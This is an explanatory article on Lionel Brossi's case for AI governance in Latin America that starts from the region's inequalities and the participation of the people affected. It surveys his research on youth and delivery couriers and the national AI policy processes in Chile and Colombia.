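# Lionel Brossi's case for regionally grounded AI governance in Latin America

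## Who Lionel Brossi is and the setting of his argument

Lionel Brossi is a communication scholar at the University of Chile who works on artificial intelligence, young people and social inclusion. He argues that rules for AI in Latin America should start from the region's own inequalities, institutions and cultures rather than from a text written for another part of the world. He also argues that the people who will live under the region's rules should help make them.

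Brossi has done most of his work on this subject with others. He edited books on young people and technology in 2018 and 2019. He was one of ten members of the Mission of AI Experts, which advised Colombia's government from October 2021 to July 2022. He now belongs to HEMISPHERES, an EU-funded network of European and Latin American institutions working on digital policy.

### From journalism to AI policy

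Brossi qualified as a journalist at the Universidad Austral de Chile in 2004. He earned a master's degree in comparative literature at the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 2008, another in communication at Austral in 2009, and a doctorate in literary theory and comparative literature in Barcelona in 2012. These dates come from his researcher profile at ANID, Chile's national research agency. Since 2013 he has taught at the University of Chile, where he is now an associate professor in the Faculty of Communication and Image. He ran postgraduate studies there from 2016 to 2018 and has directed the faculty's international relations since then.

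None of these degrees is in law or computer science. His articles reflect his training and include an analysis of the language of Chilean presidential speeches, a study of the campaign against the country's standardised school test, and another of women and sexual and gender minorities who work for delivery apps. His work on AI focuses on young people, with an exploratory study of how Chilean youth see AI and robots and a book chapter on what students need from the ethics of AI in education. In his ANID profile, he says he researches technology in relation to youth and education, and also lists AI for social inclusion, digital skills and the quality of information. He does not mention governance or regulation there. He seems to have become interested in AI governance through his concern with social exclusion.

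Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which researches the internet and society, lists Brossi as a faculty associate. He has been affiliated with the centre since 2016, alongside his post in Santiago. At the University of Chile he directs the Fractal AI Lab, which studies AI and digital media together with creativity, youth and society. He has advised the UN agencies for education and culture (UNESCO), children (UNICEF) and telecommunications (the International Telecommunication Union, or ITU). The centre's page on him also links to a September 2020 news item about members of its community who contributed to UNICEF's draft policy guidance on AI for children, though it does not say what each of them did.

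He also sits on TikTok's External Safety Advisory Council for Latin America. That gives him a view of how a large platform handles safety in the region. It is also a tie to a company with a stake in how governments there regulate platforms, and worth remembering when the subject is what platforms owe their users. (Outside the university he is a sound artist and DJ, under the name UNLIO, and machine agency is one of the themes of that work as well.)

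### Whose words they are

It takes some care to establish what Brossi himself thinks, because most of the material on AI rules is shared work of some kind. The best evidence is what he writes under his name alone, such as the research statement in his ANID profile, but that statement is one sentence long and covers his interests, not policy.

Brossi co-wrote or edited some of this work. A co-author normally endorses the whole paper, even if outsiders can't tell who drafted which line. An editor chooses the contributors and frames the volume, but may publish a chapter he disagrees with. The two roles are easy to confuse. For example, ANID's list of his books includes *Inteligencia Artificial y Bienestar de las Juventudes en América Latina* (artificial intelligence and the well-being of young people in Latin America) twice, once with the tag "comp", for compiler, and once without. A reader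 who saw only the untagged entry could think he wrote the whole book.

Group documents are even less direct evidence of Brossi's own views. A recommendation from the Mission of AI Experts is good evidence of what its members were willing to tell a government together, but poor evidence of what any one of them would have written alone, because it doesn't show who proposed an idea and who merely accepted it. The same is true of documents from a large network such as HEMISPHERES. Yet group documents may matter more in practice than anything a single professor publishes, since governments commission them. Only a small part of the work that might carry Brossi's name can accurately be described as his own argument, and a good deal more of it is better described as the recommendations of a group that included him.

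### Strategies, laws and the pull of Brussels

AI governance includes regulation, but also the other policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America*, which compares proposed AI laws in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Chile and Peru, treats national strategies and regulatory guidance as forms of governance alongside legislation. A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing, using and regulating AI; Chile calls its plan the National AI Policy. Such a plan can set priorities and assign tasks to ministries, but a company that ignores it normally breaks no law.

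That is one reason attention has shifted to legislation. In *AI Governance in Latin America*, Pomares (2025) described a region leaving behind a first phase of "aspirational AI strategies" and asked whether a distinct regional approach or a new Brussels effect would follow. The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules to other countries. Because the European market is large, a company that sells there may find it cheaper to build one product to European rules and sell it everywhere. Legislatures elsewhere may also use the European text as a model, which can produce an imported framework, meaning rules or principles written for another region and adopted with little change.

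The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and basic rights. It bans a few practices, including social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight before putting them on the market. Chatbots face lighter rules, mainly a duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for some uses and August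 2028 for others.

Saverino, Trigo Kramcsak and da Rosa Lazarotto, three researchers at a Brussels university, write that new legislative proposals in Latin America "increasingly draw on" the EU's AI Act. Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the International Bar Association, writes that the question for many countries is whether to take inspiration from the EU, the United States or neither. When that article appeared in June 2026, Chile's AI bill was still before Congress.

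A government with few specialists that borrows a European law gets a worked-out text, and its exporters face one set of rules instead of two. But Brossi questions whether a law designed around European regulators works as well where the regulator is new, short of money or missing. Levy Daniel (2025) shares that doubt, and argued in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* that governments in the region must concentrate on "context-specific frameworks". Brossi's argument is distinctive for the weight it puts on inequality and on who takes part.

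### The region the argument starts from

The newest figures on the conditions that regional rules would have to fit are in the fourth edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA, its initials in Spanish). The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) and Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) released it on 20 October 2026. It scores 20 countries on what it calls enabling factors (such as infrastructure and talent), on research, development and adoption, and on governance. The scores below come from Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026) and, for the lowest group, from TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026).

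| Position | Countries and scores |
|---|---|
| Leaders | Chile 71.4, Brazil 68.4, Uruguay 67 |
| Middle | Colombia 56.8, Costa Rica 56, Argentina 55.6, Peru 52.7, Mexico 52, Ecuador 51.8, Dominican Republic 45.1, Panama 39.3, El Salvador 37.9, Trinidad and Tobago 35.5 |
| Below 35 | Paraguay, Jamaica, Cuba, Guatemala, Bolivia, Honduras, Venezuela |

Chile scores more than twice as high as Trinidad and Tobago, and seven countries score lower still. A law that suits Chile may be beyond the means of Honduras, so calling a law "regional" can hide as much variety as calling it "imported" does. CENIA is a Chilean institution, and Chile has now come first in its index four years running. However, Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, reported that the comparison with countries in Europe and Asia exposes large Chilean gaps in infrastructure, research and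 adoption.

The clearest shortage is money. The latest regional investment figures available here are from the previous edition, published in English as Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*. The region produces 6.6% of world GDP and has 8.8% of the world's people, but receives 1.12% of global AI investment, about a sixth of what its share of the economy would predict. The foreword to the same volume cites another ECLAC study that finds a fourfold shortfall, so the exact size depends on the method, but it is large either way. Lack of interest among users does not explain it. People in the region use a great deal of AI that others own, and they account for 14% of the world's visits to AI websites, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025).

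Computing power is also scarce and very unevenly spread. Brazil holds 92% of the region's processing capacity, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). ILIA's 2025 edition already put Brazil's share above 90%. More than half of the region lacked high-performance infrastructure at the time, according to ILIA's website, although Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia did better per head. Basic connectivity is better. TeleSemana reports that mobile coverage reaches 95% of the population and that 80% use the internet, but 5G coverage averages only 28%. Fixed broadband costs 4.7% of average monthly income per head, and in 85% of the countries it costs more than the international benchmark of 2%.

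Education has moved faster. Eleven of the 20 countries now include AI in school curricula and 14 offer doctorates in the field, up from six and eight of 19 in the 2025 edition. Changes in the counting may explain part of such a steep one-year rise, and the index also added a country. Trained people are still hard to find in the labour market, and Soto and colleagues found that the region's AI talent gap with the world average had been widening since 2022. Women make up 24.8% of the region's AI researchers, though they publish more than the overall average.

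AI adoption also declines with company size. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports estimated adoption of 27.6% among large companies, 12.8% among medium-sized ones and 6.8% among small ones.

The governance figures are the most relevant to Brossi's subject. Of the countries in the index, 85% have a national AI strategy in force or in preparation, and 75% have formally put an institution in charge of the agenda. Only Brazil and Colombia have set aside an explicit budget for AI within those national frameworks. Chile, which ranks first, has not. A country can evidently do well on this index without a dedicated budget for its AI plan, so a high governance score may not mean that the country is putting governance into practice.

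ECLAC places all this within a broader diagnosis of three "development traps" that make one another harder to escape: low growth, high inequality with little social mobility, and weak institutions. Its executive secretary, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, warned at the launch that adopting AI passively could deepen the region's dependence and widen its inequalities. ECLAC's ministerial conference on digital transformation took up the same theme in early December 2026. According to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), the aim was for the region to capture the value AI generates and not simply use the technology.

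None of this proves that Latin America needs its own rules, and the people who compile the index have drawn a different lesson from it. In their preface to the 2025 edition, the directors of CENIA and of the index complained that the region moves slowly on open data and often prioritizes "regulatory debates that may inadvertently hinder technological development". On that view, building capacity is urgent, and regulation, whether designed in the region or elsewhere, can wait or at least should not get in the way. Google and Amazon Web Services contributed to that edition and the EU paid for it, so several parties to the argument had some connection to it.

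One case in the 2026 edition doesn't fit neatly into either position. Many countries in the region have no specific legal provision for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of text, which makes it harder to train models locally. The developers of Latam-GPT, an open language model trained on Latin American data, had to rely on agreements with the holders of the material, which, TeleSemana reported, limited its scale. The obstacle here is a missing rule, and the EU has had copyright exceptions for text and data mining since 2019, so borrowing from Europe might serve local ends quite well in this case.

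National scores also capture inequality only partly. The index covers some differences within countries, such as those between women and men in research or between large and small firms. But Chile's score of 71.4 does not show whether a teenager in a poor district has the skills to question an AI system's answers, or whether anyone consulted her before her school started using one.

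## Young people, inequality and control of the technology, from 2018

Before he edited a book on AI, Brossi worked on what young people could and could not do with the internet. In 2018 he and seven colleagues published a collection of 37 articles on the subject, *Jóvenes, transformación digital y formas de inclusión en América Latina* (Young people, digital transformation and forms of inclusion in Latin America) (Cobo, Cortesi, Brossi et al., 2018). Nearly 400 people from 29 countries had sent in proposals. The editors chose six themes, which did not include AI: identity, civic participation, learning, the economy and culture, privacy and safety, and rights and responsibilities.

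The book took a broad view of digital inclusion, which means having the access, skills and opportunities to benefit from digital technology. In the prologue, María José Ravalli of UNICEF Argentina wrote that equipment, a connection and training were not enough, and that young people also had to be able to take a full part in society and influence the matters that concern them. In the introduction to the section on civic participation, Brossi, Andrea Valdivia and Ezequiel Passeron noted that a young person's chances of taking part through technology depend on schooling, digital literacy, equipment, and social and economic circumstances. They were still hopeful that technology could help young people play an active role in democratic societies. They did not discuss who owned the platforms young people would use.

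Brossi was already working on AI by then. He told El Mercurio (2023), a Chilean newspaper, that he had worked on a project on AI ethics and governance at Harvard in 2017 and had continued to work on the subject since. His next edited book combined the two lines of work.

### The 2019 book

Brossi edited *Inteligencia Artificial y bienestar de las juventudes en América Latina*, a 276-page book by 46 authors, with Passeron and Tomás Dodds. In their prologue, Ravalli and Sandra Cortesi called it the first collective work on AI and young people's well-being to focus on Latin America and draw on voices from the region. Yadira Palenzuela Fundora's 2020 review, *Reseña*, went through the book's five parts in turn. Palenzuela Fundora, a psychologist with a doctorate from the University of Chile, was reviewing a colleague's book, as she belongs to a youth research group at the university.

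| Part | Texts | Countries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is and is not | 3 | Chile, Brazil, Mexico | Definitions, history, myths |
| Inclusion and exclusion | 5 | Colombia, Costa Rica, Argentina, Chile | Infrastructure, children's rights, Instagram, video games, online search |
| Education | 4 | Chile, Mexico, Brazil | Computational thinking, digital skills, online reading, automated tutoring |
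| Well-being, safety and privacy | 5 | Brazil | Data collection, disinformation, connected toys |
| Stories told across several media | 6 | Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Spain | Netflix, Instagram Stories, a voice assistant |

According to Palenzuela Fundora, the editor of the opening part cited Boston Dynamics' robots as an example of general AI, meaning AI with all the characteristics of human intelligence. The example has aged badly, because those robots moved impressively but had nothing like that range of abilities.

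The chapters on inequality and responsibility have held up better. Brazilian contributors used national survey data to show that social inequality carries over into children's digital skills. Others, writing on privacy, objected that companies and governments often leave young people to protect themselves by reading privacy policies, and argued that the producers of the systems should carry much of the responsibility. In the chapter closest to regulation, Rocha and Guío drew on their work in Colombia to argue that every AI policy, guideline or application should put children's rights first, backed by legal guarantees as well as ethical principles. The proposal is theirs, though Brossi helped to publish it.

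### The argument about infrastructure

Brossi's own contribution to this part of the debate is a chapter he wrote with Dodds. In the sentence that Palenzuela Fundora quotes from it, they warn that it "would be a grave error to neglect technological infrastructures" when discussing the political and cultural development of users. She sets out the surrounding argument in her summary of the whole part on inclusion, so other contributors may share some of it. It runs as follows:

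1. A few private companies, mainly in the United States and China, own the infrastructure on which AI depends.
2. The way they design it affects how young people deal with one another and take part in politics and culture.
3. It also affects young people who have no access to it.
4. A policy that only provides connections and training therefore leaves the owners' decisions untouched, and cannot be enough.

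Palenzuela Fundora does not explicitly attribute the conclusion about policy to Brossi and Dodds, but the rest of the argument leads to it.

The claim about ownership has held up well. Filgueiras (2023), in *Desafíos de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, independently made a similar argument, that Latin American countries risk depending on others for data, critical infrastructure and technical capacity, which narrows their choices when they design rules. Malacalza (2025), in *A propósito de las cruzadas tecnológicas en América Latina*, described a US–Chinese "techno-duopoly" and a layered dependence that extends to surveillance, 5G and technical standards. The region's small share of global AI investment also supports the claim. Filgueiras also stressed how uneven the region is, with centres of technological excellence beside deep poverty.

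The book includes a Chilean case study of how Instagram's design affects its users. The researchers found that the interface encourages people from very different backgrounds to present themselves in similar ways to get likes, while other ways of living drop out of view. In a chapter from Argentina, Bonilla and Crovo describe young people who do not know that algorithms select what they find online, and who miss opportunities because they cannot judge it critically. Teaching would help them a good deal, so skills still matter, even though they may not be enough.

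A system could affect people who never use it, for instance through decisions that others make with it. A ministry might use software to choose which families receive a benefit, and its choices would affect families without internet access too. Filgueiras cites research on this kind of harm to the poorest.

The argument is weakest on remedies. A government that accepts it could regulate foreign companies more strictly, pay for public computing, or support local firms, which are very different policies. In comments to El Mercurio, Brossi proposed another remedy, which was to involve the social sciences, the humanities and ethics from the design stage onwards. He said that societies put technology into use before they discover its consequences, and that its designers are generally white men from industrialised countries, which biases the design even before biased data make it worse. Brossi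 has criticised both who designs AI and who owns it, but these complaints need separate answers, because a company in California could hire a far more varied design team and still own everything.

### Asking young people themselves

Brossi has also argued for involving affected people in policy, which can mean anything from consulting them to sharing the decision. UNICEF was working on this question when it drafted its 2020 guidance on AI for children. It held a workshop in São Paulo in March of that year, the fourth in a series of regional meetings, and interviewed participants for *How can we build child-friendly AI in Latin America and the Caribbean?* (2020). Armando Guio, then an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, wanted a method for finding out what interests children share, so that adults would not impose their own ideas. Patricia Peña, who directed the Chilean foundation Datos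 Protegidos, saw Chile's new discussion of AI policy as a chance to include children. Yves Bastos of the software company Ilhasoft was more doubtful, because he thought it difficult to move straight to AI for children while the region still struggled to provide basic education and equal opportunities.

Brossi is not among the five people interviewed. He may well have helped with the draft, but neither UNICEF nor the Berkman Klein Center identifies a contribution by him, so the draft's recommendations cannot be attributed to him.

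His position is clearer in the book chapter *Student-centred requirements for the ethics of AI in education* (Brossi, Castillo and Cortesi, 2022). Brossi, Castillo and Cortesi start from the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education, a 2019 international statement, and argue that students should have a voice in the design, development, deployment and regulation of AI in education. They warn that "adult-centric perspectives" may keep young people out of decisions that matter to them. They also give advice on method, drawn from student-centred design and research in Latin America. They do not test whether rules made with students work better than rules made without them.

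In *Chilean Youth's Perspectives Towards AI and Robots*, Brossi, Castillo Hinojosa and Takahashi (2023) gave a structured questionnaire to 30 young Chileans (15 male, 14 female and one non-binary) and sorted the answers by theme. The respondents all lived in cities and came from several income levels. Most knew little about AI, and some had learned what they knew from films or the news. They were broadly enthusiastic, especially about its use in medicine and the environment, but wanted machines to assist people rather than replace them.

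Some of the answers bear directly on governance. Respondents accepted robots as helpers with grading, and one 13-year-old girl thought a robot would do it better because teachers make mistakes. But they wanted people to decide university admissions, because people could consider more than marks. They also wanted clear responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars, and protection for the personal data that customers give to automated services. They liked the idea of using robots for surveillance, and barely discussed what it might mean for human rights.

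A government could use these answers to decide what to ask in a proper consultation, but not to estimate how many young Chileans hold each view, because the sample is small and entirely urban and the article is inconsistent about participants' ages. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 23, the methods section gives 12 to 17, and the quotations include people aged 21 and 23. The authors also used ChatGPT to improve transcriptions and translations, so the exact wording of a quotation should not carry much weight.

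The survey belongs to an international project that started in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan in 2021 and added Chile in 2022. Its designers may not have had Chile much in mind when they wrote the questions, which is a little awkward for research meant to bring local voices into the debate.

The findings are also dated, since the authors submitted the article in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Cadem's *Tecnología e Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), a national online survey of 2,046 people aged 13 and over conducted that June, is a better guide to opinion at the time, although it used quotas rather than a random sample. Universidad Autónoma de Chile's *III Encuesta de Percepción Social de la Inteligencia Artificial en Chile 2025* (2025) tracks changes in attitudes from 2023 onwards and covers the dilemmas AI creates in personal relationships.

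In his interview with El Mercurio, Brossi said young people had told his team that they found humans irreplaceable in emotional matters, yet felt more comfortable asking a bot about sexuality or mental health than talking to an adult. He also cited figures from Todo Mejora, a suicide prevention campaign, where use of the chat service had risen by 400% in a year while telephone contacts stayed level. He took this as a sign that public policy should develop such tools for times when services are full or closed. He insisted on extreme care, human auditing and mental health professionals to supervise the design.

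The safeguards are sensible, but the figures show only that young people preferred chat to the telephone. They may have preferred typing to speaking, regardless of who or what answered. A journalism student's thesis at the University of Chile, *Uso de sistemas chatbots para la detección y prevención del suicidio* (2026), has since examined how young people interact with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in this context. Brossi appears to have been its adviser.

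### Couriers and the rules of an app

The best evidence for the infrastructure argument comes from *Resistencias sobre ruedas* (Cortez Oviedo, Ibáñez Canelo and colleagues, 2023), a study of women and gender-diverse people who delivered for apps such as Rappi, PedidosYa and Uber Eats in 2020 and 2021. Brossi is the third of its four authors. The team worked in Santiago and in Córdoba, Argentina, without trying to compare the two cities. They followed couriers' Facebook and WhatsApp groups, went along on deliveries by day and by night, and held four online focus groups with 22 participants in total, aged 22 to 41: 11 women, five non-binary people and six men.

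Couriers in Córdoba said that any pause, even for a puncture, a crash or an illness, could lower their ranking and therefore their pay. "They take you for a machine," one woman said. In Santiago, a migrant courier found that Uber's navigation was sending her bicycle through tunnels as if it were a car. Orders also took couriers further and further from the centre. One in Córdoba, worried about safety, would log out, ride back and log in again, losing a lot of working time.

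An app's design can therefore control a working day as firmly as a manager's orders, though workers find ways around it. Some couriers in Córdoba left the apps altogether and found customers through feminist Facebook groups, where one said each courier kept the whole fee. Migrant women in Santiago supported one another with friendship and sometimes housing, but the researchers did not find the same kind of organising around gender there.

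The study also complicates the point about foreign ownership, because Rappi is a Colombian company. The couriers did not tie every complaint to a particular app, so their accounts don't establish that Rappi treats couriers the way its foreign competitors do. Still, software from a Latin American company won't necessarily suit the people who work under it.

The researchers call their findings preliminary. They heard how couriers experienced the rankings but did not inspect the software, so they cannot show how it calculates a score. They criticise the lack of state regulation and point out that governments do not recognise the street corners where couriers wait as workplaces that should have basic facilities. They make no policy proposals, but a labour regulator could take some fairly precise questions from the study, such as whether an app may penalise a sick worker and whether couriers have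 a right to know how it ranks them.

### Palenzuela Fundora's objections

Palenzuela Fundora thought the 2019 book essential reading but objected that its authors never worked out what they meant by "youth". Some used the word only to label the people they were studying or hoped to reach. Others treated it as an age range or a stage of development and explained young people's habits by their age. She thought this sometimes hid what young people do and make for themselves online. She also found the idea of youth well-being underdeveloped.

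Brossi's later work partly addresses her point. In the 2022 chapter, he and his co-authors refer to young people's "multiple identities and voices", and in the 2023 study, he and his colleagues state that youth is not homogeneous and that future research should address differences of age, gender, income and place. But they report what "participants" thought without comparing richer and poorer respondents, or younger and older ones, and they could hardly have done so reliably with 30 people. The courier study separates groups better, since the researchers narrowed it to migrant women in Santiago and gender-diverse people in Córdoba, but some of its participants were around 40.

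She was also uneasy that Brazilians had written all five texts on well-being, safety and privacy. She took this as a sign of how advanced the Brazilian debate was, but felt it unbalanced the book, and she wondered how much other countries still had to do to protect their young people. None of the three later studies fills that gap. Privacy comes up in the Chilean interviews as one worry among many, and the couriers talk mostly about safety and pay. This work offers little help in deciding how data protection for children should differ between, say, Chile and Honduras.

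Her most political objection was that the contributors should have stated their position more plainly and challenged the transnational companies, governments and particular institutions more sharply. This is a little unfair to Rocha and Guío, who did demand legal guarantees. It applies better to the infrastructure argument, which identifies who holds power over the technology but not what they should be made to do. The courier study names the apps but contains no specific demands of them, and in the El Mercurio interview Brossi called for public tools and human oversight without singling out a company. He was in a better position to press a government from October 2021, when he joined the mission advising Colombia.

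## National AI strategies in Chile and Colombia, 2020 to 2025

Colombia launched the Mission of AI Experts on 21 October 2021, and Chile launched its first National AI Policy a week later. The Mission's final document recommends giving farmers and students a say in AI systems meant for them. Chile, where Brossi works, had by then invited thousands of people to discuss its policy.

### How Chile made its 2021 policy

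President Sebastián Piñera asked for a national AI strategy in August 2019, when Chile's science ministry, MinCiencia, was still new. The government planned to launch the strategy in April 2020. Social unrest and then COVID-19 delayed it, according to the OECD's database of AI policies, which links the extra time to a broad participation process (OECD, 2025).

That process had two stages. In the first half of 2020, people used regional working groups, self-convened meetings and themed online sessions to discuss what the policy should cover. From 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021, anyone could comment on a draft through an online form.

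More than 8,000 people took part in the first stage as a whole. Some accounts give a figure of 1,300, which covers only the self-convened meetings. Both figures appear in *Inteligencia Artificial y participación en América Latina* (Hernández, Canales and de Souza, 2022), an evaluation for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales.

| Route | Meetings | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
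| Regional working groups | 69 | 400 | Academia 39%, industry 30%, public sector and civil society 17%, others 14% |
| Self-convened meetings | 70 | 1,300 | Civil society 36%, industry 35%, academia 22%, public sector 7% |
| Online thematic meetings | 15 | No separate figure | No breakdown |
| Consultation on the draft | None | 209 | 180 individuals, 29 organisations |

If the total of 8,000 is right, about 6,300 people must have attended the 15 online meetings, an average of more than 400 at each, so most of them can't have said much. MinCiencia's own report on the consultation, *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), gives a lower total of more than 7,000 participants, including the policy's expert and interministerial committees. Neither source explains the difference or says whether a person who went to two meetings was counted twice.

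The 209 people who answered the consultation were unrepresentative of Chile's population. About 71% were men, half lived in the Santiago region and 87% had a university degree. No one replied from three regions. Only about 19 respondents were 25 or younger, including five under 18. Brossi's later study of 30 young Chileans included more young people than the national consultation did.

### What the comments changed

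MinCiencia revised its draft AI policy after respondents objected that it put infrastructure before people, implying that buying equipment mattered more than developing expertise. The ministry moved talent to the top, reasoning that trained people would let Chile supply AI solutions as well as consume technology. It also added an objective on training workers, and included local needs and realities in a principle that had dealt mainly with Chile's place in the world. These changes brought the policy closer to the kind of regional argument Brossi makes.

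After comments on the section about data, the ministry also added a commitment to update Chile's privacy law using lessons from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. People who take part in making local policy may well want to borrow a foreign rule, so participation does not always produce regionally designed policy.

Hernández and colleagues' Chilean informants were mostly dissatisfied. One said that the public draft differed from the text the experts had discussed, and that the questions steered people towards agreement. Others complained that the policy neglected the social and cultural issues raised in the meetings. They still found its treatment of data protection superficial, despite the new commitment. The evaluation is inconsistent about whether the ministry used their contributions. The answer is "partially" in the chapter on Chile, but no in the comparison of countries.

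The evaluation's complaint about traceability is stronger. Participants could not follow a suggestion from the meeting or form to the final text. MinCiencia's report, published four months before the evaluation, partly addresses this criticism. It lists changes objective by objective, and the ministry put the detailed results online. But it doesn't list the suggestions the ministry rejected or explain why, so a respondent could learn that talent had moved up the list but not why her own suggestion was left out.

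### The 2024 update

Chile's government reopened the policy in 2023, concentrating on governance and ethics. It began with UNESCO's readiness assessment, which measures how prepared a country is to govern AI in terms of its law, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technology. According to MinCiencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), Chile was the first country to use the assessment, and more than 300 people took part between June and September 2023. An online consultation from January to March 2024 drew 640 people, three times as many as the first online consultation.

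Chile consulted the public again, and the assessment let some people speak months before the ministry put its proposals online. This answers one of the criticisms in the evaluation, that none of the governments it covered had told participants about any later stage of dialogue. The consultation still asked people how far they agreed with actions that officials had already drafted.

The new objectives include:

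- promoting responsible AI use that takes account of the perspectives of children and adolescents;
- opening AI research to a wider range of social groups;
- revising labour law to protect workers whose rights suffer through technological change;
- encouraging discussion of AI governance within Latin America.

The first objective is close to what Brossi and his co-authors had argued about students, though there is no evidence that he had anything to do with it. Children and workers cannot enforce a policy objective. The accompanying action plan has 177 initiatives across 14 ministries, according to a presentation published by the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS, 2025). Without an explicit AI budget, many of those initiatives may have little effect.

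### Brossi's place in Chilean policy

Brossi is not among the 11 experts named in the 2024 update, and there seems to be no published statement by him on either version of the policy. According to an undated biography, ScholarLink's *Dr. Lionel Brossi*, he has worked on official commissions in Chile and Colombia on AI governance, disinformation and children's rights online. The biography does not specify which subjects belonged to which country. Official documents support the claims that he advised Colombia on AI and Chile on disinformation, but not that he sat on a Chilean AI commission, as the biography could suggest.

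The Chilean body was the science ministry's advisory commission against disinformation (Comisión Asesora Ministerial contra la Desinformación), created in 2023. Its minutes for 24 August 2023, *Acta Sesión N°4*, list Brossi among the members who met to review the draft of its first report. That report, Anguita, Bachmann and colleagues' *El fenómeno de la desinformación* (2023), reviews experience in Chile and abroad, and Brossi is one of its nine authors. The minutes of the next meeting, *Acta Sesión N°5* (2023), do not list him and introduce a new member, Antoine Faure. They give no reason for his absence, and he may have left the commission or just missed the meeting.

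### The Mission of AI Experts

In Colombia Brossi had a formal role in AI policy. Sandra Cortesi, with whom he has written and edited several works, directed the Mission. The other members were Malavika Jayaram, Clara Mosquera-Lopez, Urs Gasser, Alejandro Jaimes, Marcelo Cabrol, Carol Hullin, Riel Miller and Alejandro Correa Bahnsen. They held four plenary meetings in nine months and otherwise worked in small groups on three projects:

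- an online platform to teach people about AI, including those with no technical background;
- a policy laboratory on gender and the future of work, with the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce and the government agency iNNpulsa;
- a roadmap for using AI in ecologically sustainable development.

The final document, *Recomendaciones para el desarrollo y fortalecimiento de la IA en Colombia* (Gómez Ayerbe, Mujica and colleagues, 2022), appeared in July 2022. The Mission's government secretariat and the Inter-American Development Bank wrote it, drawing on the members' ideas and suggestions. It makes nine recommendations and states that it does not bind any of the experts.

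Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues put inclusion first. They argue that a few people hold most of the knowledge about AI, which can deepen inequality, so the government should make a particular effort with historically marginalised groups. Courses alone are not enough, because much of the available material is too technical for beginners.

They also want algorithmic impact assessments, in which communities and other interested parties examine a system and judge whether its use is acceptable. They argue that a government that deploys AI without these assessments can lose track of how it reaches decisions, which makes errors and bias harder to spot and leaves the public less able to question or appeal the result. Although the document strongly emphasizes Colombian conditions, it takes this idea from the AI Now Institute in New York.

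The recommendation on data is that AI systems that work with speech or text in Colombia should be trained on Spanish that includes Colombian vocabulary, and on the country's other languages. A system trained on Spanish from elsewhere might misinterpret a Colombian farmer's description of a crop disease, and one trained only on Spanish would not work for someone speaking an indigenous language.

Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues welcome Colombia's training of about 100,000 programmers but warn that technicians may struggle to compete with their peers abroad. They recommend adding AI to subjects such as law and medicine and drawing on the social sciences and creative fields, where they think the country is strong. They also advise against copying other countries' talent, which would keep Colombia from developing its own.

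The case for local design is most explicit in the fifth recommendation, which says that officials should understand the local labour market and education system before they propose anything, because technology can aggravate existing problems in unequal or violent societies. Elsewhere the document criticises waiting to see what works in other countries and then importing it, which is often expensive and sometimes fails. It recommends small experiments at home instead. But it also urges Colombia to follow international standards and build lasting ties with leading foreign universities.

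Nobody should treat the document as Brossi's own text. One of its suggestions presents Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, as a useful example of AI-related employment, without discussing how much the workers earn or how the platform treats them. Those questions are central to the study of couriers that Brossi co-wrote the following year.

### A voice for farmers and students

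If AI is to help agriculture or education, Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues write, farmers or students should take part in developing and deploying it. They should know how it works and what it does, and have a voice in the process. The document does not set out the stages, but its other recommendations supply most of them. For an app that advises farmers when to plant, they would work roughly like this:

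1. Officials use interviews and focus groups to find out how farmers make decisions and whether planting dates are even the problem.
2. Developers collect data that represent the farms where people will use the app, and the words and languages those farmers use.
3. Farmers help assess the likely effects and judge whether the app is acceptable.
4. After the launch, auditors examine the algorithm, and farmers have enough information to challenge bad advice.
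5. The government reports regularly on results and revises its policy, again with farmers involved.

Involving farmers this early could prevent expensive mistakes. An app designed for irrigated farms won't help farmers who rely on rain, and a farmer would probably notice the problem before a programmer in Bogotá did.

The document leaves open what happens if the farmers reject the app. They might be able to stop it, or only to object. The difference matters even more for students, because a farmer can usually ignore bad advice, but a student may have no choice about a system her school uses to grade her work.

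The Mission's process was also fairly closed. It based its final document on expert meetings, events and project workshops, and the document mentions no consultation with farmers or students. Hernández and colleagues list the Mission's founding document among four Colombian AI policy texts on which the government never invited comments.

The Mission finished weeks before a new president took office, and its members hoped to influence the 2022–2026 national development plan. In February 2025, Colombia adopted a new national AI policy, CONPES 4144. Its six headings are ethics and governance, data and infrastructure, research and innovation, skills, risk, and adoption. Like the Mission's recommendations, the policy covers data, talent and ethics, but so do most national AI strategies, so the overlap does not show that the government drew on the Mission. Better evidence would be a more specific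 idea from the Mission that appears in the policy, such as a commitment to let communities assess an algorithm before an agency uses it.

### What consultation can and cannot do

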